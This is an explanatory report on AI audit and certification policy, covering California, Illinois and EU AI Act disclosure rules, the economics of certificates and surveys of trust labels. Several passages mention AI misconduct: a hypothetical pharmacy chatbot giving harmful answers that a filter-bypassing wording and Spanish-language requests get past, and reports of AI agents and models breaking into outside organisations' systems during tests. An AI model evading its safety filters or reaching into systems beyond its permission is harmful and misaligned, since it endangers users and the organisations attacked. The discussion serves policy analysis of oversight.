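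As introduced in February 2025, Bauer-Kahan's bill would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information about a client without the client's written permission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The few exceptions included subpoenas, official inquiries from regulators, lawsuits brought by the client, consultation with another enrolled auditor and quality reviews by professional bodies.

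The Legislature removed this rule before passing the bill. The enacted law therefore neither requires nor forbids auditors to publish their findings. Whether they publish depends mostly on their contracts, and an AI company can make confidentiality a condition of hiring them. Accountants must also follow their profession's rules on client information. The agency can adopt further standards of professional conduct for auditors, so a confidentiality rule could return without another vote in the Legislature.

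### Arguments over the California laws

Supporters wanted the state to decide who is competent to judge an AI system. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that nobody had set reliable standards for the people who test advanced AI. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked that the state would set goals such as safety and privacy while independent experts checked whether AI systems met them. It also expected the laws to build public trust. Both arguments appear in *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Bauer-Kahan chairs that committee, so it was not neutral about her own bill.

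The committee was analysing a more ambitious draft than the version Newsom signed. The draft would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for compliance with the law and a higher one for systems that clearly exceeded it. The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the higher level because it would give careful developers "a credible way to show it". For each standard, the commission would have had to publish which law and type of AI system it applied to and when it was last revised.

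Business groups criticized this design. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, objected that a Californian definition of "exceeding" the minimum would add to a patchwork of state rules, and pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The final law has no commission and no higher level, which removes the grounds for both complaints but also gives a careful developer less to show the public.

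The objections to AB 1405 were partly about whether the auditing profession was ready. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, complained that AI audits had no comprehensive standards, no strong rules for auditors' conduct and too few resources to carry them out. It first raised these points as concerns, but by August it formally opposed the bill (Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025)). The committee replied that auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and that more would appear as demand grew.

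The Chamber, TechNet and two other groups also wrote a joint letter against AB 1405. They asked that auditors have a duty to keep business information confidential unless the law compels them to disclose it. They also asked for clear standards by which companies, shareholders, the public and the courts could evaluate auditors' reports and rely on them. These requests are hard to combine because the public cannot evaluate a report it never sees. Courts can order a company to hand over a report, and shareholders may have some influence over management, but the public would have to rely on the auditor's reputation.

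California's legislators have several times considered requiring public summaries of AI audits. An early version of SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), would have made operators publish a high-level summary of their audits, but legislators removed the audit requirement. The same happened with SB 503, a bill on AI in health care. AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that was still before the Senate in July 2026, also included a summary requirement. Legislators dropped a proposed audit from SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for leading AI developers, but that audit's results would have gone to the Attorney General, not the public.

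California did enact one mandatory audit when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the law requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The bill's July version allowed the Attorney General to share specified information from these audits with government agencies and public prosecutors for enforcement, but did not list parents as recipients.

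Illinois went further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires annual independent audits of major AI developers, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. The law applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California committee's description of the bill, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings in a conspicuous place on its website.

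OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, so they presumably did not expect such a summary to expose their trade secrets. But a summary can be very general. The audit also checks whether the developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. A summary reporting full compliance would show that the company keeps its own rules, but readers would still have to read those rules to judge how strict they are.

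The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress from June 2026, offered a compromise. Licensed IVOs would have audited large developers twice a year, and a federal centre would have published periodic reports on the combined findings. The public could have learned that, for example, a third of developers had weak controls, but not which ones.

### What the EU AI Act makes public

The European AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it has a listed sensitive use, such as choosing between job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. For some biometric systems, which identify people by their faces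 or other physical features, a "notified body" must do it. This is an independent certifier that a national authority has approved.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the system or its documents. An employer who sees the CE marking on recruitment software learns that the provider claims to have met the legal requirements. Standards organisations call this a first-party declaration, not a certificate. It is more credible than an ordinary promise because a false declaration can lead to penalties.

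The public will get most of its information from an EU database. European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the provider of a system with a listed use must enter and keep up to date:

- the provider's name and the system's trade name;
- the system's purpose, the kind of data it uses and, briefly, how it works;
- whether the system is on the market, off the market or recalled;
- the countries where it is available;
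- the number, expiry date and a scanned copy of any certificate from a notified body;
- the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

The instructions may prove the most useful item. Article 13 of the Act requires them to give the system's accuracy in testing and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A job applicant could use them to find out whether recruitment software works worse for older candidates, which no certificate would show. However, providers write the instructions themselves, and the Act gives them some discretion over when a breakdown by group is appropriate.

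The database also has gaps for some of the most sensitive systems. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, entries omit the certificate and the declaration of conformity. Biometric systems are the main listed use that can need an independent certificate, so the public won't be able to see the certificate in many of the cases where one exists. AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity go into national registers instead, which Article 49 does not require to be public.

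A provider may also decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the provider must still register the system. The original Act also required a short summary of the provider's reasons. A 2026 amendment removed this requirement, so the public will see which exemption the provider claimed but not the reasons for it. A false claim would keep a system out of the high-risk rules altogether, and outsiders now have less information with which to challenge one.

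The full evidence is in the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before selling the system. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the documentation's purpose as showing that the system complies with the requirements. The documentation contains the design choices, the risk assessment and the signed test reports, and it is available to the authorities but not to the public. *Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the rule that authorities, notified bodies and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and source code. The rule has exceptions, taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, for cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The rule restricts the people who receive the documentation, so a provider remains free to publish its own test reports.

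Almost none of this applies yet. In July 2026, the EU passed an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The requirements for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the standards that providers need, which covers quality management. The confidentiality rule has applied since August 2025, more than two years before providers have to register anything.

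### The case for withholding

The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the official explanation of the confidentiality rule, begins with "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. It also mentions trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. Cooperation is probably the most important of these for certification. An auditor learns more when engineers speak freely and hand over internal records, and engineers will do less of both if they expect their words to be made public. In a voluntary system such as California's, a company that fears publication can decline the audit.

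Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe how the Act divides information about general-purpose models, the kind that power most chatbots, among three audiences. Sensitive information goes to a narrow audience under a duty of confidentiality, companies that build on the model get what they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content. A code of practice adds detail to these rules. Margoni and King relate this arrangement to the EU principles of transparency and proportionality.

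Whether a finding should go only to the narrow audience depends on what someone could do with it. The answer can vary a lot within a single report, as it does for the findings on Dosewell, the invented chatbot.

| Finding | Reason to withhold it | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to about 1% of dangerous requests in English and 11% in Spanish | People looking for dangerous advice would learn to ask in Spanish. | Spanish-speaking customers would learn to check doses with the pharmacist. |
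| The exact wording that got past the filter | Anyone could copy it and perhaps use it on other chatbots. | Other researchers could repeat the test. |
| The pharmacy chain's instructions to the model | A competitor could copy them. | Few customers would benefit. |
| Missing records of when the filter was down | It would reveal a weakness until staff fixed it. | Customers would learn that the chain might not notice a failure. |
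| The certification body's refusal in March | It would embarrass the chain. | Customers would learn that the chatbot had recently been much worse. |

Security justifies keeping the exact wording secret, perhaps for a long time. Security is a weaker reason to hide the failure rates, since anyone who speaks Spanish could discover the problem with a few questions. SB 813 does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, and the refusal would be hard to present as a trade secret.

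Companies also need time to fix faults. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish the details. A certification body could do the same with Dosewell. This would justify delaying publication, but not withholding the details permanently. During the delay, customers would go on receiving bad advice in Spanish for three months. The pharmacy chain could reduce the harm by immediately telling customers not to rely on the chatbot for dosing advice in Spanish, without revealing how the tests had worked.

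### The case against withholding

A company can hide damaging information by calling it a trade secret, and outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing the information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secrecy claims as one of the difficulties in enforcing the AI Act, although Article 78 is meant to protect legitimate secrets. This is a bigger problem for the public than for regulators, who can at least demand the information.

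The California committee gives examples of faults that outsiders found. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that an automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, which Twitter then confirmed. The more people who can examine a system or its test results, the more likely it is that someone will notice what the auditor missed. However, both faults were visible in the system's behaviour. Ordinary users would have little chance of discovering a danger that appears only in rare conversations, and an auditor's unpublished results may be the only evidence of it.

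Withholding test details also makes it harder to keep the auditor accountable. If an IVO used an easy test and approved a dangerous chatbot, the summary of its methods might still look respectable. Another expert would need at least a sample of the questions to see that they were too easy. California's agency can suspend an IVO for failing to follow appropriate standards, but it is unlikely to learn of such a failure if only the IVO and a satisfied client have read the report.

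### Who decides what to publish

Under the laws above, the company usually chooses what to publish. It owns the audit report in California, writes the instructions in the EU's database and publishes the summary in Illinois. A contract may also give it a right of pre-publication review, which lets it see a draft of anything the assessor wants to publish. The company may then catch a factual mistake or notice that a paragraph would help an attacker. But if it can also refuse permission to publish, or delay publication until the model is out of date, the public gains little from the assessor's freedom to reach its own conclusion.

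Anthropic proposed a different arrangement in June 2026, in a framework for regulating advanced AI that the California committee quotes at length. Each large developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report and have access to its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review covering the quality of the developer's analysis, any disagreement with its main claims, and whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and how much they mattered.

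The evaluator could not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but the developer should generally not be able to restrict anything else the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. This deals with the problem of exaggerated secrecy quite well. The public still cannot see the redacted material, but an evaluator who has seen it can tell them that something important has been withheld. The developer and the evaluator could still disagree about whether a particular detail was confidential, and would need someone to settle the dispute.

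*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes keeping the full report confidential and publishing only a standardised summary. If the company wrote the summary, the auditor would vouch for its fairness. In Dosewell's case, a conscientious auditor would refuse to approve a summary that gave the average failure rate of 3% but left out the much higher rate in Spanish. The standard format would also make companies easier to compare than free-form reviews do. But an auditor who thought the company had behaved badly would have less room to explain why than under Anthropic's proposal.

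Both proposals depend on the evaluator hearing about problems. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how contentious communication with an evaluator can be. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press covered both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

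Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, since the answer depends on what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees do become more cautious with outside evaluators, the evaluators' reports will be less complete even before any redaction. AB 1405 would not help much, because it protects an auditor's employees when they report the auditor's misconduct, but not an AI company's employees when they speak to an auditor.

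## How is publishing results supposed to create trust and accountability?

The main argument for publishing results is that outsiders cannot tell careful AI developers from careless ones. A customer can see within minutes whether Dosewell, the invented pharmacy chatbot, answers quickly and politely, but may use it for a year without learning whether it would refuse a request for a dangerous dose. If an independent body tests the chatbot and publishes the result, customers can choose the safer product, which gives companies a reason to make their products safer. Economists have studied this idea since the 1970s and have worked out when it fails.

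### The market for lemons

George Akerlof described the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. Sellers know which kind they have, but buyers do not, so a buyer will pay about $7,000, the average value. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car keep it, and mostly lemons remain on sale. Once buyers realise this, they offer only $4,000, and good cars stop selling, even though buyers would have paid up to $10,000 for a car they knew was good.

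*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. A company that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing describes itself in much the same language as one that does not, so buyers discount both companies' claims equally. The careful company therefore cannot charge more to cover its higher costs.

The comparison needs some adjustment, because Akerlof's buyers stop buying, whereas people and businesses buy a great deal of AI. They can judge from experience whether a model writes good code, and developers compete hard on that. Applied to AI, the lemons argument implies that companies will neglect qualities buyers cannot see, such as how a chatbot handles rare but dangerous requests.

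### Signalling

Good sellers can escape the problem by doing something that bad sellers would not find worthwhile. Michael Spence analysed such signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the course harder to complete.

A certificate could signal that a product is safe if only companies with safe products gain by applying. Suppose a certificate brings a pharmacy chain $300,000 in extra profit and the audit costs $100,000. A chain with a safe chatbot applies and gains $200,000. A chain with an unsafe chatbot would also have to spend $500,000 on repairs to pass, for a net loss of $300,000, so it does not apply. Customers who see the certificate can therefore infer that the chatbot is safe.

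If the audit were so easy that neither chain needed repairs to pass, both would apply, and customers would learn only that a chain could afford $100,000. Readers therefore need to know how demanding the test was as well as who passed it. If the certificate became worth $700,000, the careless chain would pay for the repairs and apply too. Customers could no longer tell from the certificate which chain had been careful all along, but both chatbots would be safe.

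### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that a company's silence should reveal its quality. Suppose every pharmacy chain has a safety grade from A to D for its chatbot, which it can keep private but cannot fake. The A chains publish at once. Customers expect this, so they assume that a silent chain has a B, C or D. The B chains are better than that assumption implies, so they publish as well. Customers now assume that a silent chain has a C or D, so the C chains publish to avoid being taken for Ds. Only the D chains stay silent, so customers can infer their grade.

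Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, laws requiring publication would be unnecessary, but AI certification mostly fails to meet the conditions it depends on.

In the example, customers know that every chain has a grade. But many AI companies have never applied for a certificate, so customers can't easily tell a company that failed from one that never applied. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt can be enough to keep bad news private. The doubt remains because AI registries don't list applicants that failed.

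Publishing also has no downside in the example. A real company has to pay for the audit, and the results may help its rivals or someone who wants to sue it. If these downsides outweigh the benefit of showing a C grade, the C chains won't publish either, and customers cannot distinguish them from the D chains.

Customers must also notice that a result is missing and assume the worst, which people do not do reliably. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), one player saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another player then guessed it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the other players then tended to guess too high. Someone asking a pharmacy chatbot about ibuprofen is probably thinking even less about missing information than a player whose only task was to guess a number.

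The grades must also mean the same thing for every company. AI developers can choose among many tests and publish the results of the ones they do well on. A careless company may not know its own grade because, for example, it never tested its chatbot in Spanish.

Unravelling is more likely when the buyers are businesses. A hospital choosing between three vendors can ask each for its latest results, and it will probably be suspicious of a vendor that refuses.

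### How much a certificate should change someone's mind

Even an honest test makes mistakes, so a certificate can only change the odds that a system is safe. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI systems meet a safety standard and 400 do not. Half of each group applies for certification, and the test passes 95% of the applicants that meet the standard and 30% of those that do not. (These figures are also invented.)

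In a hypothetical market of 1,000 AI systems, 600 meet a safety standard. A certification body tests 300 systems that meet the standard and 200 that don't. It certifies 285 of the first group and 60 of the second, so 83% of certified systems meet the standard. The other 655 systems either failed the test or were never tested, and 315 of them, or 48%, meet the standard. A customer who knows only that 60% of all systems meet the standard should therefore raise that estimate to 83% for a certified system and lower it to 48% for an uncertified one.

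If the certification body publishes failures too, customers can tell the systems that failed from those that never took the test. Of the 155 systems that failed, 15 (10%) meet the standard. Of the 500 that never took the test, 300 (60%) meet it. The figure for certified systems remains 83%. Publishing failures thus helps customers avoid the worst systems and stops them from suspecting untested systems unfairly. It also damages the reputation of the 15 good systems that failed, so a fair scheme would let them retake the test.

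Retakes create a similar problem if they are secret. Suppose every system that fails tries once more without any repairs, with the same chance of passing as before. In total, 102 bad systems now get certificates instead of 60, and the share of certified systems that meet the standard falls from 83% to 75%. A customer who could see every attempt would know which systems had needed two. (Real companies often do make repairs after failing, which is a benefit of testing that this calculation leaves out.)

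### When the wrong companies apply

Adverse selection occurs when the least trustworthy applicants are the most eager to obtain a certificate. This could easily happen with AI, because a company that customers doubt has more to gain from a certificate than a company with a good reputation, which may not need one. Researchers have found adverse selection among websites that display privacy seals.

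Suppose 40% of the good systems and 80% of the bad ones apply, and the test is easier than before, passing 95% of the good systems and 80% of the bad ones. The certification body then certifies 228 of the 240 good systems that apply and 256 of the 320 bad ones. Only 47% of certified systems meet the standard, compared with 72% of uncertified systems, so a customer would be better off choosing a system without a certificate.

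| What the customer knows about a system | Equal applications, harder test | Adverse selection, easier test |
|---|---|---|
| It has a certificate | 285 of 345 are good (83%) | 228 of 484 are good (47%) |
| It has no certificate | 315 of 655 are good (48%) | 372 of 516 are good (72%) |
| It failed the test | 15 of 155 are good (10%) | 12 of 76 are good (16%) |
| It never took the test | 300 of 500 are good (60%) | 360 of 440 are good (82%) |

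With these numbers, the certificate is misleading only if there is both adverse selection and an easier test. With adverse selection and the harder test, 70% of certified systems would meet the standard, compared with 55% of uncertified ones. Without adverse selection but with the easier test, 64% of certified systems would meet it, compared with 57% of uncertified ones.

A certificate is evidence that a system is good only if good systems are more likely than bad ones to get it. The chance of getting it is the chance of applying multiplied by the chance of passing. Under adverse selection with the easier test, that chance is 40% × 95% = 38% for a good system and 80% × 80% = 64% for a bad one.

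Even if the scheme published failures, only 47% of the systems it certified would still be good. Customers would need to know how hard the test is and whether certified systems later cause less harm than uncertified ones. The pass rate is weak evidence of how hard the test is. It is 86% in the second scenario and 69% in the first, but a strict test could also have a high pass rate if mostly careful companies applied.

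### From a published result to a consequence

A company is accountable if someone can make it explain its conduct and face consequences. Publishing results provides the information, but someone with some power over the company still has to read it. Readers vary in the powers they have and the information they need.

Users have the most at stake and usually the least power. Before following Dosewell's advice, a pharmacy customer needs to know whether the chatbot is reliable on their kind of question in their language. A warning on the screen would probably help more than a report on the certification body's website. A customer who sees the warning could check with the pharmacist, but is unlikely to change pharmacies because of a chatbot.

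Business buyers can refuse to sign a contract. To decide, they need to know exactly which version and configuration the auditor tested, how the results compare with other vendors', and which faults remain unresolved. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that SOC 2, a data-security examination, became effectively mandatory without any law because large customers began to demand it from suppliers. But those customers usually read the reports in confidence, so they can put pressure on vendors without the public learning the results.

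An insurer has to estimate how often a system will cause harm and how much each case will cost. If a certificate allows up to 5% harmful answers, a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time and one that fails 4.9% of the time both qualify, so the insurer would want the actual rates and a history of incidents. It can then charge riskier companies more or refuse to cover them.

Investors need results for the whole company over several years, because one well-tested product may be unrepresentative. Many investors also lack the skills to interpret the results. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt their firm had expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the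 investors' belief does not show that companies with stronger practices do better financially.

A court needs to establish what a company knew about a danger, when it learned of it and what it did next. A certificate alone is little help with this. A dated report of Dosewell's failures in Spanish, followed by six months of inaction, could greatly help an injured customer's case, whatever weight the law gives to the audit itself.

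Regulators can often demand the full records, so they depend less on publication. Published refusals and withdrawals of certification could still help them decide which companies to investigate. If a product's failure is public, people can also ask the regulator why it is still on sale.

Journalists need company names, comparable results and enough detail about the method to explain what a failure means. They can report findings to people who would never open a registry, but they can also overstate or understate a risk. The headline "Chatbot gives 60 dangerous answers" would alarm readers about a product that passed its test, while a story that reported only the 3% average would leave out the problem in Spanish.

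A company may also respond before anyone reads the results. If the pharmacy chain knows its results for each language will be public, it has a reason to test Dosewell in Spanish and fix the failures before the auditors arrive.

### The case for certifying outcomes

In a paper published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certificates should cover what AI does for people as well as how companies manage it. They distinguish "responsible AI", which concerns internal processes, from "trustworthy AI", whose real-world outcomes outsiders can verify. They argue that car buyers judge safety by tests, certificates and incidents on the road rather than by the dealer's word alone. Internal processes can also disappear with little notice. The paper's examples include Meta, which disbanded its responsible AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated its Ethics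 & Society division.

The paper compares ten existing laws, standards, labels and other tools. None requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. ISO/IEC 42001 gets the top score for assurance but the lowest as a market signal. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certification scheme, gets the top score as a market signal.

The proposed certificate would have several tiers, like the LEED rating system for green buildings. Companies could reach the lowest tier with evidence that many responsible developers already collect, and would need stronger evidence of benefit to move up. For Dosewell, the lowest tier might require a low rate of harmful answers, and a higher one might require evidence that customers make fewer dosing mistakes. Evidence of fewer mistakes would be more useful but much harder to collect, because a pharmacy seldom learns what its customers took at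 home. LEED also lets a building offset weaknesses in one area with strengths in others. An AI certificate would need a minimum safety standard so that a company could not offset dangerous advice with, say, good documentation.

The paper cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey as evidence that the public lacks confidence. In that survey, 59% of the US public and 55% of the AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly. In a global study from the same year, fewer than half of respondents trusted AI systems. These figures show that trust is low, but not whether it is lower than companies deserve. If many companies are careless, the doubt is justified, and a certificate that reassured people would do harm. The surveys also don't show that certification would change anyone's mind.

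Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. This is their reply to the worry that companies lack the necessary measurements, and it is convincing for risks but less so for benefits, which they find no mature way to measure. They tell people who would prefer regulation that certification can start while the law catches up, and they point to Connecticut, which in June created a pilot programme for independent verification organizations. They also concede that many buyers care more about price, convenience, speed or brand, so they want procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance prices to take certification into account.

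### Industry leaders' calls for certification

Some industry leaders have also asked for certification. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, spoke about recent incidents in which AI agents had tried to get into real organisations' systems. He called for an international standards body and a certification process that is proportionate to the risks and can change quickly with the technology, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI needs "real and effective safety standards" that people can have faith in, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

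In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led body that would vet the most advanced models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also support independent testing (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). FINRA lets anyone look up a broker's disciplinary record for free, and an AI body that copied this would publish more unfavourable results than most current schemes do.

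Signalling theory offers one explanation for these leaders' enthusiasm, since companies that expect to pass a test have the most to gain from it. A costly certificate could also burden their smaller competitors. In *Safe, as They See It*, Brinsa (2026) is concerned instead by Hassabis's remark that certification should be proportionate to the risks "as we see it". If a developer needs a certificate to release a product, whoever grants it decides which evidence counts and whose interpretation is official. Brinsa therefore wants independent assessment, under criteria published in advance, whenever an AI system becomes much more autonomous. Otherwise, a constantly changing certification process could become a private negotiation.

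Michael McGrath, a European commissioner, told the summit that people, businesses and public institutions will stop using AI if they lose trust in it, according to 刘 (2026), in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. But if the systems are unsafe, people are right to stop using them, so certification would help only if it made the systems safer or showed people which ones already were.

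### Does transparency produce trust?

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned whether openness creates trust. She observed that institutions had become more open while trust in them seemed to have declined. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and publishing information ends secrecy without preventing deception. A company could publish a thousand pages of true statements and still mislead readers by putting poor Spanish-language results in an appendix. People may also write more evasively when they know their words will be made public, which makes the public record less honest.

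O'Neill wanted people to trust those who deserve it, not to trust everyone more. To do that, people need information they can understand and check. A failure rate of 3% is of little use to a customer who doesn't know whether 3% is good or how it was measured.

O'Neill's criticism applies more to publishing large volumes of documents than to certification, since a certification body reads the documents on the public's behalf. Customers must then decide whether to trust the certification body, and perhaps the accreditation body that checked it. O'Neill accepted that any such chain of checks has to end in trust somewhere. Publication can still give that trust a better basis, because outside experts can then catch a lazy auditor. Greater openness may also have caused the decline in trust that O'Neill observed simply by revealing conduct that deserved distrust.

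Publication can also hurt the most candid companies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company which documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak. A risk it recorded but did not address may harm it more than one it never acknowledged. Suppose Dosewell's owner publishes its 11% failure rate in Spanish, while a rival chain has never tested its own chatbot in Spanish. Newspapers write about Dosewell, and worried customers move to the rival, whose chatbot may be worse.

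Something similar may have happened to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, both disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own test records. 刘 reports that by mid-October, the European Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about such incidents. Serious violations can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The public should welcome a regulator that follows up on disclosures, but other developers may have noticed that a company that had never searched its records would have had less to disclose.

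Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that certification can reward trustworthy companies without the drawbacks of transparency alone. It avoids those drawbacks only to the extent that the details stay private, which means journalists and injured customers cannot see them either. Keeping the details private also conflicts with the paper's own view that trustworthiness requires evidence the public can inspect. A law that made every company run and publish the same tests would remove much of the disadvantage of being open, because the rival chain would also have to test its chatbot in Spanish. Companies would still have little reason to look for problems that the required tests did not cover.

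## Do people trust an AI system more when it is certified?

A certificate can steer customers towards safer products only if customers trust a certified system more than an uncertified one. Researchers have tested this by showing people labels for AI systems and asking how much they trust the systems. Most found that a label raises trust, but the effect ranges from nothing to more than 40% of the rating scale. Participants usually rated systems that did not exist, and their answers may not match how they would act.

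### The Digital Trust Label in a Swiss survey

The earliest of these studies used a real label, the Digital Trust Label, which is meant for digital services in general rather than for AI. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, launched it in January 2022. On its web page *Digital Trust Label*, the foundation compares it to an organic label combined with a nutrition table. The label shows that a service meets certain mandatory criteria and gives users some information about the service in plain language.

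A company that wants the label asks for an audit. Outside auditors check the service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a committee of auditing experts reviews their report. The company must fix any faults before it receives the label, which lasts three years and requires two further audits.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested the label on AI by surveying 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant picked one everyday use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one with more at stake (diagnosing an illness, screening job applicants or approving a loan). They read descriptions of both systems and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label, answered questions about it and rated the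 systems again after being told that both had received it.

With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the everyday ones. Willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61 for the high-stakes systems and from 72 to 76 for the everyday ones. People still trusted the labeled high-stakes systems less than the unlabeled everyday ones.

Scharowski and colleagues stress that the label had a greater effect when more was at stake. That is fairly clear for willingness to use the systems, but less so for trust, partly because trust in the everyday systems started higher and had less room to rise. A common measure of effect size, the average rise divided by the spread of the individual changes, is about 0.5 for trust in both kinds of system. For willingness to use, it is about 0.5 for the high-stakes systems and 0.3 for the everyday ones. Willingness to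 use AI in hiring rose especially sharply, from 36 to 64, although only 66 people had chosen that scenario.

The survey compared each person's ratings before and after they heard about a label, which controls for differences in how much people trust machines in general. But it had no group that rated the systems twice without hearing about a label, so it cannot show how much the ratings would have changed anyway.

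The questions asked between the two trust ratings are a bigger problem. Participants rated how important the label's criteria were to them, then said whether they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label. About 71% said yes. Anyone who said yes and then gave the same trust rating as before would appear to contradict themselves. This could create a demand effect, in which participants work out what a researcher expects and answer accordingly. The survey is good evidence that people think a label should raise their trust, but weaker evidence that it does. Scharowski and colleagues themselves recommend that later studies compare separate groups. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owned the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, but the researchers designed and analysed it independently.

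They also interviewed 12 people for an hour or more each. The interviewees liked the label mostly because it eased their worries about privacy and data protection. Some pointed out that it gave no figures for how often the AI was right, and that without them it could even lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction". In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

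Some of the extra trust therefore probably rests on a misunderstanding. If Dosewell, the invented pharmacy chatbot, had the Digital Trust Label, a customer might think "reliability" meant that its dosing advice was correct. But an auditor applying the reliability criteria would check, for example, whether the company had taken steps to keep the service running.

### Experiments with other labels

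*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported an online study in which seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they could not easily pick out favourable results afterwards.

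The largest effects come from three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*. They randomly assigned people to see a label or not, which avoids the main weakness of the Swiss survey, where people had to rate the same system twice. They also measured cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent, and affective trust, the belief that it means well and is honest, on scales from 1 to 7. One of the statements used to measure affective trust was "MyJob cares about my well-being."

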